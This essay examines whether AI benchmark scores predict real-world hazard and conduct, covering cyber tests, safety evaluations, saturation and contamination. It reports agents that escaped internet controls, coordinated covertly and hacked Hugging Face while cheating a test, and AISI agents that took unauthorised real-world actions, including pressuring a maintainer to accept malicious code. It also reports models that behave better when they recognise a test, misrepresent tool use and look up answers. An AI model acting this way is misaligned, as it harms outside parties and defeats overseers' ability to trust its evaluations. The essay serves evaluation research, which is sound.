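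Old flaws in a benchmark can also inflate a hacking score. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an account of OpenAI's published figures, notes that the model scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The model may have learned about the old flaws in training, or the new ones may be harder to exploit. Either way, 39% is the better guide to attacks on software whose owner has patched the known flaws, while 100% may be closer for an organisation years behind on its updates.

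AISI has also tested models against its own research platform. It used a staging copy with the same defences as the live platform but no real data, and gave the models an ordinary researcher's access. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that several models found and exploited critical flaws that its engineers had missed. For under £150, a model found an attack that chained five steps to reach other users' data.

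A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one caught some of it, such as repeated attempts to take on other users' permissions. This is among the most realistic evidence available, but AISI was looking for flaws and nobody was trying to remove the models from the systems, so it doesn't show whether an alert would have come early enough for a security team to stop the attack. When the models reviewed source code, many of the problems they labelled serious turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit, and sorting them took a lot of the most experienced engineers' time.

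### Attacks in the field

If the scores track deployment hazard, attacks should eventually increase as scores rise, unless safeguards and better defences offset the effect. There are signs of this in Britain. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes an NCSC warning that attackers have increasingly used autonomous AI tools since September 2026. The tools search the internet for exposed systems, then quickly try weak passwords and other simple tricks. Some attackers have broken into organisations or disrupted their work. The Jakarta Post also mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

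These attacks look very different from the ones in the hardest tests. The NCSC found that attackers were using old weaknesses, but faster and more persistently. According to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers combine the tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a trade association's summary of the NCSC's annual review, says that none of the AI use the agency saw in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack.

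A benchmark of hard tasks can easily miss this kind of harm. Suppose an attacker can try 100 organisations a month and gets into 2% of them. A tool that lets him try 1,000 gives him 20 victims instead of two, even if it is no better than he is at any single break-in. The hazard rises tenfold because an easy task now takes less effort. A test that records only the hardest network a model can break into would not detect this increase, which a model well behind the frontier could cause.

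The evidence that harm has risen overall is much weaker. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026. It gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them nationally significant. One year's counts can't show a trend, and that year ended just before the increase the NCSC describes. Incident counts also don't measure losses, and a single attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, which caused severe and prolonged disruption, could outweigh hundreds of small ones. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, expects an unprecedented rise in incidents "in the coming months", but a forecast isn't evidence that harm has already risen.

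Even a clear rise in attacks would be hard to attribute to better models. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* notes that most successful attacks still rely on known flaws, weak passwords and tricking people, which attackers used long before they had AI. A victim whose password was guessed usually can't tell whether a person or a model guessed it. Free attack tools such as Artex and Cairn also appeared in 2026, so the autumn rise may be due more to convenient software than to more skilled models. Enrolment in the NCSC's early-warning service grew by 52% in a year, so people could notice more attacks even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

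Harm may also lag behind the scores. Developers restrict and monitor their strongest models, so most criminals have to wait for similar capabilities in models they can download. UK AISI found in 2025 that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones on its cyber tests. Haigh now puts the gap at 4 to 6 months and expects open models to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security. If he is right, the attacks of autumn 2026 reflect roughly the frontier scores of that spring, and it is too early to look for the effects of the models that beat Zero Energy. (Agents have also caused incidents during testing, such as one that UK AISI investigated on its own ranges, but those are evidence about how models behave more than about what criminals do with them.)

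### Software, where outcomes are easier to see

Programming benchmarks raise the same question, and here researchers can observe the outcome directly, by timing developers or asking a project's maintainers whether they would accept a piece of code.

METR did the first of these in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but still believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. The tools dated from early 2025, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, AI appeared to save time. But METR considered the estimate unreliable because many developers had become unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI. They were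 probably holding back the tasks on which it helped most.

The developers were skilled and doing familiar work, yet they misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points and got its direction wrong. A security expert's impression that AI made an attack much faster, or a criminal's boast that it did, is therefore weak evidence of how much difference AI made.

METR also checked SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in open-source software and their solutions are run through automated tests. METR found that the projects' maintainers would not have merged half of the solutions that passed, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Working code can still be hard to read, ignore the project's style or cause trouble later. The comparison is a little harsh on the models, since a human contributor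 would normally get comments and a chance to revise.

Halving hacking scores on this basis would be a mistake, because an attacker needs code to work only once, while software developers may have to maintain it for years. If ugly code breaks into a server, it has done everything the attacker needed. For hacking, the gap between test results and real-world results comes mostly from defenders, unfamiliar systems and the risk of getting caught.

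### What the logs reveal

A final score doesn't show how an agent got its result. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should also read the logs, the full records of an agent's instructions, actions and output. They reviewed hundreds of logs from well-known benchmarks, along with findings by AISI, METR and others, and found that some scores were too high and others too low.

Some scores were too high because agents looked up answers instead of solving the task. Hacking agents found puzzle solutions on blogs, and programming agents copied fixes from a project's later history. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' best run on one training network, the agent captured 19 of 27 flags, but it had read published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14. It isn't always obvious what counts as cheating, since many real attackers also look up known flaws. But nobody publishes a step-by-step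 solution to a particular company's network, so the verified figure is a better guide to performance on real systems.

Other scores were too low. In some evaluations, tool-use errors accounted for half or more of the failures, and adding a missing tool often raised performance by over 10%. A scoring bug in one set of METR's software tasks made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse than it was.

For their own case study, Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, which tests whether an agent can handle airline customers while following company policy. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had answers that contradicted the policy, eight gave ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Across 13 agents, the average rate of getting a task right five times in a row was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones.

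Those averages imply that agents succeeded on the faulty tasks less than 2% of the time, so leaving those tasks out was bound to nearly double the score. The researchers had also started their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, which is a sensible way to find wrongly marked failures but would tend to miss tasks that agents wrongly passed. The corrected score is probably closer to the truth, though it may be a little too high.

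The logs also showed a difference that an airline choosing between two models by score would have missed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for a refund or upgrade that the policy forbade.

Logs can run to millions of tokens, so evaluators use other AI models to read them, and those models make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and that people can check a sample of the judgements. They also think that reading a few logs closely is more useful than extra runs. This seems especially true when a developer uses hacking tests to conclude that a model is safe. A missing tool or a broken connection can produce a score of zero, just as a lack of skill can, and rerunning the faulty test would give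 the same result.

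## Do tests of a model's conduct predict its conduct in use?

A model that can break into a network may never try to, and one that can explain how to make a poison may refuse. So safety also depends on a model's conduct, meaning how often it refuses dangerous requests, gives harmful answers, deceives its user or does things that nobody authorised. Conduct tests should be easier to check than capability tests, because a developer can compare a released model's behaviour with what the tests predicted. OpenAI has published such a comparison for ordinary chat. There is much less evidence for agents that work alone for hours, and some of it shows them behaving worse than expected.

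### Common requests and rare ones

Most conduct tests consist of prompts written in advance. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 (81%) cover only known risks, such as toxic language or a fixed set of jailbreaks. Another 33 test for new examples of familiar failures, and only two test for unforeseen failures. Only about a third list the risks they leave out. Most of the benchmarks also score safety as pass or fail, so the typical result is the share of familiar dangerous requests that a model refuses.

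The number of harmful answers this implies depends on how common each kind of request is, which Yu and colleagues account for with a simple formula:

harmful answers per request = (1 − refusal rate) × share of requests that are of this kind

The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the shares from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations. These are the results for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024.

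| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of all requests | Harmful answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | about 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | about 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | about 70 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | about 11 |

The model refuses sexual and violent requests at similar rates, but the sexual requests lead to almost ten times as many harmful answers. The formula leaves out severity, so the higher count doesn't mean that sexual requests are the greater danger.

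Yu and colleagues say that the weighting preserves the ranking of models. This is true within one kind of request, where the weighting multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but the ranking by overall score can change. Claude 3 Opus refused slightly more than Haiku across the whole benchmark (84.4% against 82.7%), but it refused only 68.8% of the sexual requests. Summed over the four kinds of request in the table, Opus would give about 20,000 harmful answers per million requests and Haiku 12,800, so the model with the better overall score would give 56% more harmful answers.

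The absolute numbers are probably too high. The formula assumes that an ordinary request about violence is as likely to draw a harmful answer as a benchmark prompt written to provoke one. Many ordinary requests, however, are for thrillers or history homework. WildChat's users also knew that their conversations would become public, so they may have avoided sensitive subjects. Yu and colleagues claim only that even rough usage data can change how a score looks, and their figures support that.

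The number of users matters too. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A health authority deciding which company to call first would want the second comparison. A parent would want the first, since a smaller user base doesn't make a chatbot any safer for one particular teenager. (The usage figures are rough, and the AI grader agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 responses.)

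### Failures too rare to show up

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. A service with 10 million uses a day could then have up to about 30,000 failures a day.

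More tests lower the limit on the failure rate, but slowly. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same rule to 100,000 conversations and gets a limit of about 0.003%. At 10 million uses a day, that still allows 300 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million tests with no failures. These figures assume that the test prompts are a fair sample of real use. If the tester chose unusually difficult prompts, the real rate may be much lower, and if the prompts miss the situation that causes the failure, the calculation is worthless.

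One possible way around this is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that the model refuses in one attempt may still draw a harmful answer once in 5,000 attempts. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Testers can measure it even when they haven't seen a single failure.

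Their method uses the ten test queries with the highest probabilities and assumes that the worst cases get worse in a regular way. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| One query in | Elicitation probability Q | −ln Q | |
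|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 6.9 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4.6 | measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 3.1 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | 2.0 | forecast |

The third column falls by a third at each step. So if none of a tester's 1,000 queries works more than about one time in 100, the tester would expect 100,000 queries to include one that works about one time in eight.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with up to 100,000 generated queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the single worst query were that close. The average error for these worst-query forecasts was about fiftyfold, so the ones that missed must often have been far off. Underestimating risk is the worse mistake for safety, and these forecasts were too low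 only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

The method assumes that people ask the same kinds of question after release as in the test, that the pattern among the worst queries continues beyond the ones tested, and that users don't adapt. But someone who finds a jailbreak that works one time in eight will use it again and tell other people. The experiments never went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while going from 1,000 test queries to one day's 10 million uses requires extrapolating over four. Jones and colleagues expect the forecasts to hold that far out, but they haven't checked, because generating the real answers would cost too much.

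Other researchers make rare failures more common in testing, then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by creating unsafe versions of a model, which give harmful answers more often. In its example, 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time. But each estimate applies to a single query, so someone still has to work out which queries people will send. Making the unsafe version also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders rarely have.

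Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's answers. They break one small probability into a chain of larger ones. If a tenth of prompts produce a long answer, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and a tenth of those produce a runaway one, then the runaway rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the method searches near the prompts that got furthest. It can work with as few as 200 evaluations, but they have tried it only on wasteful behaviour, such as endless or repetitive answers. Because they generate the prompts artificially and the results depend on how they do it, they warn against reading the probabilities as rates in real use.

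### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from records of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another AI model checks it for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as giving disallowed sexual content or lying about having used a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the released model. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

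Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, the simulation's predicted rates of misbehaviour correlated with the observed rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was correct in 7 of 13, about what would be expected by chance.

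That second number is a problem for anyone who uses difficult prompts to judge whether a new model is safer than the last. Such prompts may still reveal serious failures, but here they gave little indication of whether ordinary users would see more or fewer of those failures.

The correlation of 0.91 is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are thousands of times more common than others. A forecast can rank them roughly correctly and still be several times too high or too low for each. A harder test is to compare the simulation with a forecast that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it did better in 8. Developers most want to know about these categories,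 but they can't tell in advance which they will be.

The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model does sums with its web browser while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the simulated software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a poor copy more easily than they can predict what people will ask in the future.

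OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing results unfavorable to its method. The researchers registered their hypotheses and scoring rules in advance and fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes. But they revised the forecasts after the model's release and corrected two errors after seeing the results. The data also exclude business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files.

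Outsiders can't check the original work because its conversations are private, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated it with the public WildChat dataset. Although WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. That is accurate enough for an outside auditor to tell common problems from rare ones. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

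Agents are hard to replay because their next step depends on the state of files, websites and other programs at the time. Running an unreleased model on the live versions could cause the very harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model simulate these tools, using records of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code and other aids, an AI judge mistook the simulation for the real session 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%. A good forecast requires a realistic simulation, but realism doesn't prove that the forecast will be right about serious misconduct.

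Replaying conversations can also miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including one, while a service with 10 million conversations a day would have about one a day. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* therefore recommends ordinary tests for rare but severe risks, and simulation for the range of problems users are likely to meet.

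### When the model recognises the test

Real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. When a model recognises that it is being tested, this is called evaluation awareness. If the model then behaves better, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in use.

Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to spot by having GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records in six groups of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions.

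A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it during the work. GPT-5.2 labelled every record from SWE-bench as a test, yet it never mentioned an assessment of its alignment in its written reasoning during that benchmark. Such mentions appeared 0.018% of the time in real use but 26.8% of the time in tests designed to tempt a model into scheming, which are the tests developers most need to trust.

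There is much less evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. OpenAI says that it has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, and Williams and colleagues found that it seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. A forum post, *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that this awareness was METR's main concern about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It also says that a study of the internal workings of Anthropic's Mythos model found the model recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour with no sign of either in its written reasoning. If that is right, counting how often a model mentions a test will miss some cases in which awareness changes its behaviour.

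Even a modest change in a model's conduct when it detects a test could badly distort its score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of tests correctly, the measured failure rate will be about 0.12%. If it also mistakes 5% of real uses for tests, the failure rate in use will be about 1.9%, or about 16 times the measured rate. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones well enough to correct a score.

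Tests could also overstate how much harm a model would do in use. A model that takes a scenario for fiction may do things to imaginary people that it wouldn't do to real ones. Multiplying every test result by a safety factor would then make some forecasts less accurate.

### The unauthorised actions of 2026

In July 2026, two sets of cyber tests led to attacks on real organisations. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and exchanged information through an improvised message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and was running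 with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the breach. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly concluded that the scoring required more, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain in score.

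The earlier warnings came from observed misconduct, not from a test score. In late May, an internal team noticed activity on the message board and forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

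After the breach, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Those rates might have predicted trouble better than any refusal score if someone had tracked them at the time. But OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring, so that it would catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the breach. The new monitoring's later success doesn't show that it would have raised the alarm in June, or how many false alarms it would have raised.

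Independent investigators could not settle this question. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, weeks after the first signs.

The other case happened at Britain's AISI while it was comparing two of its simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

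| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

On these counts, Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. Neither figure is a good estimate for any other setting. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules, although agents also broke the rules in runs without that fault. The runs were not independent either, since later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI can't yet tell how far the main agent believed its situation was fictional, and it says it cannot estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The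 other five models had no failures, but that is weak evidence too, because 44 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of almost 7%.

AISI writes that the behaviour was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved, so in effect it cleared newer models based on the good conduct of older ones.

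OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT could hardly have predicted that an agent would break into another company's computers. Sheahan and Carroll list 19 kinds of misbehaviour, from encouraging self-harm to calculator hacking, and none of them covers such a break-in. A larger sample of chats wouldn't have helped, because an ordinary chat doesn't give a model a nearly impossible task, many hours to work on it and internet access. Misconduct that is extremely rare in chats may be common under those conditions.

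The rare-event problem was therefore not the main obstacle at AISI. If a model misbehaves in 21% of runs in some setting, 13 independent runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers needed to try that setting earlier, in a properly sealed environment, and to watch the agents as they worked. At OpenAI, even a perfect test before release would have come too late, because the company was already running the model responsible and had no plans to release it.

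## Why does a proxy that once worked stop working?

Like AISI's judgement about internet access, a benchmark can go out of date even if the evidence for it was once good. Models may reach the maximum score, developers may start optimizing for it, the answers may leak into training data, or people may begin using models in ways the test didn't cover.

### Models reach the top of the test

A test is saturated when models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. That ceiling can be below 100%. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% from knowledge alone.

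Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. By their definition, a benchmark is saturated when the scores of the best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that the test seems to allow. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap. If R is the gap divided by its standard error, the index is

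S = exp(−R²)

The saturation index equals 1 when the top five models tie, and falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the error. Saturation was high or very high (an index of at least 0.7) in 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%), including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

The share of saturated benchmarks depends on how the researchers count questions. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculate the error as if each test had the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose the top five models score between 90% and 93% on a test of 10,000 questions. Counting 100 questions gives an index of 0.56, while counting all 10,000 gives almost 0. Using the full count could only lower the number of saturated benchmarks. When the researchers tried it, the order from most to least saturated hardly changed, so the index is better for comparing tests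 than for deciding whether one is saturated. The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the ceiling, so the 29 may include tests on which the best models do equally badly.

Age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated. This is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller error, but a longer test can also separate more closely matched models. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Neither open-ended answers nor private questions made a clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that privacy doesn't help.

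Tests without an obvious maximum score can saturate too. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

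Saturation makes scores bunch together on most tests, but on time-horizon tests it widens the interval around the estimate, because the model fails too few tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move that model's estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The estimates also depend on human completion times, which are uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that correcting for this might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but that the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

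Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers could take that much time away from their jobs.

AISI's short cyber tasks have reached the same point. Mythos Preview completed the six longest, which AISI estimates would take an expert at least eight hours each, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps the limit because, without it, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. The limit is sensible for tracking a trend, but results under it understate what an attacker who used more tokens could do.

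A perfect score can't rule out a hazard, because that requires an upper limit on what a model can do and the score gives only a lower limit. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, so Mythos Preview's results don't show whether it would fail at tasks that take 40 hours or 400, and a much more capable successor would get the same score.

This weakens the EU Code of Practice's shortcut for models that score no higher than an earlier one. If the earlier model scored 100%, every successor meets that condition, so the Code's other conditions have to catch any increase in danger. Similar scores on short tasks can already hide a difference. In July 2026, UK AISI found that an open-weight model roughly matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, but only the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks.

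A saturated test can still show that a model far behind the frontier lacks a skill, and a perfect score on realistic attacks is a good reason to restrict a model. The risk is that people read more than this into the results. In slides about their study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn that regulators often can't update fixed lists of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. They think the worst case is a saturated test that was never very valid, because people may believe it has settled the question.

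### Developers aim at the score

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) explains that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar form, which is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

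A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose that

score = hazard + error

where hazard and error are independent, the variance of hazard across models is 1, and the variance of the error is 0.25. The correlation between score and hazard is then 1/√1.25, or 0.89. Now suppose that developers start training to the test, some much more than others. Their scores reflect that effort as well as the hazard, and the variance of the error rises to 1. The correlation falls to 1/√2, or 0.71.

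A correlation of 0.71 makes the test far less reliable for clearing models. If hazard and error are both normally distributed, a model that scores 2 points below average has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of being more hazardous than average with the smaller error, and about a 1 in 13 chance with the larger error.

The errors in this example still average zero. A rule that restricts models with high danger scores also gives developers a reason to push the errors downwards. A developer whose model is half a point over the threshold can make it half a point less hazardous. Or it can make the test underestimate the hazard by half a point, perhaps by training the model to fail questions like those on the test. Either way, the model passes. The second option is often cheaper, because the knowledge that makes a model dangerous in biology also makes it useful to biologists, who pay for it. (A model that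 behaves better when it recognises a test can cause the same error even if its developer never intended it.)

Even an honest company can produce misleadingly low scores. If it trains 100 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest danger score, it is partly selecting for errors that happen to lower the score. When hazard and error have equal variance, error accounts for half of the winner's apparent advantage, on average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows that very strong selection for the best score still works if extreme errors are rarer than extreme values of the thing people care about. If extreme errors are more common, stronger selection mostly finds bigger errors, and in the worst case it makes the real outcome worse.

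Selecting for luck is one of four forms of Goodhart's law in a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises:

- **Regressional:** choosing the best score also selects for favourable error.
- **Extremal:** a relationship that holds over the usual range fails at extreme values.
- **Causal:** changing the proxy doesn't change the outcome, as with the heart drugs in CAST.
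- **Adversarial:** someone exploits the gap between the proxy and the goal on purpose.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured the effect while training a legal reasoning model. The researchers rewarded the model for surface features of its answers and separately tracked a true reward. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The model added so much of the rewarded features that its answers reached the length limit. Such training optimises a model against its proxy far harder than a company would normally optimise against a safety benchmark, so a regulator would probably see a slower and less complete failure.

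A high score that drops when the questions are changed slightly is a likely sign of training to the test. The benchmark MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks to make this comparison. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated it, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. Comparing the results with those of human programmers, or of models released before the original benchmark, would help separate the two explanations.

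METR's time horizons may be exposed to the same pressure. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that in 2025 the leading models had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR's data then had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could have improved its result by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the case for rapid progress also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other data. Those results support the overall trend, but a safety decision about one model depends on that model's own result.

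### The answers leak

Contamination happens when test questions, often with their answers, get into a model's training data. The model can then recall answers it couldn't have worked out. A few copies of a benchmark can be enough to raise the model's score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a small model trained on clean examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on a similar amount of clean data. On one set of maths problems, the contaminated model even beat a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples, by 44.5% to 37.5%.

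*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found an unusually clear case of benchmark leakage in a released model. The researchers tested four public base models, which haven't had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write the test's next questions in order, with the right answers and even a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

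The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first of the four models to last. Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base fell from 79.9 to 78.6 and moved into first place. This correction is deliberately harsh, because a model may have memorised a question it could also solve. If ERNIE could have earned about two-thirds of the lost credit without the leak, its average would match Hy3's original score. So the leak makes ERNIE's score untrustworthy, but it doesn't prove that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

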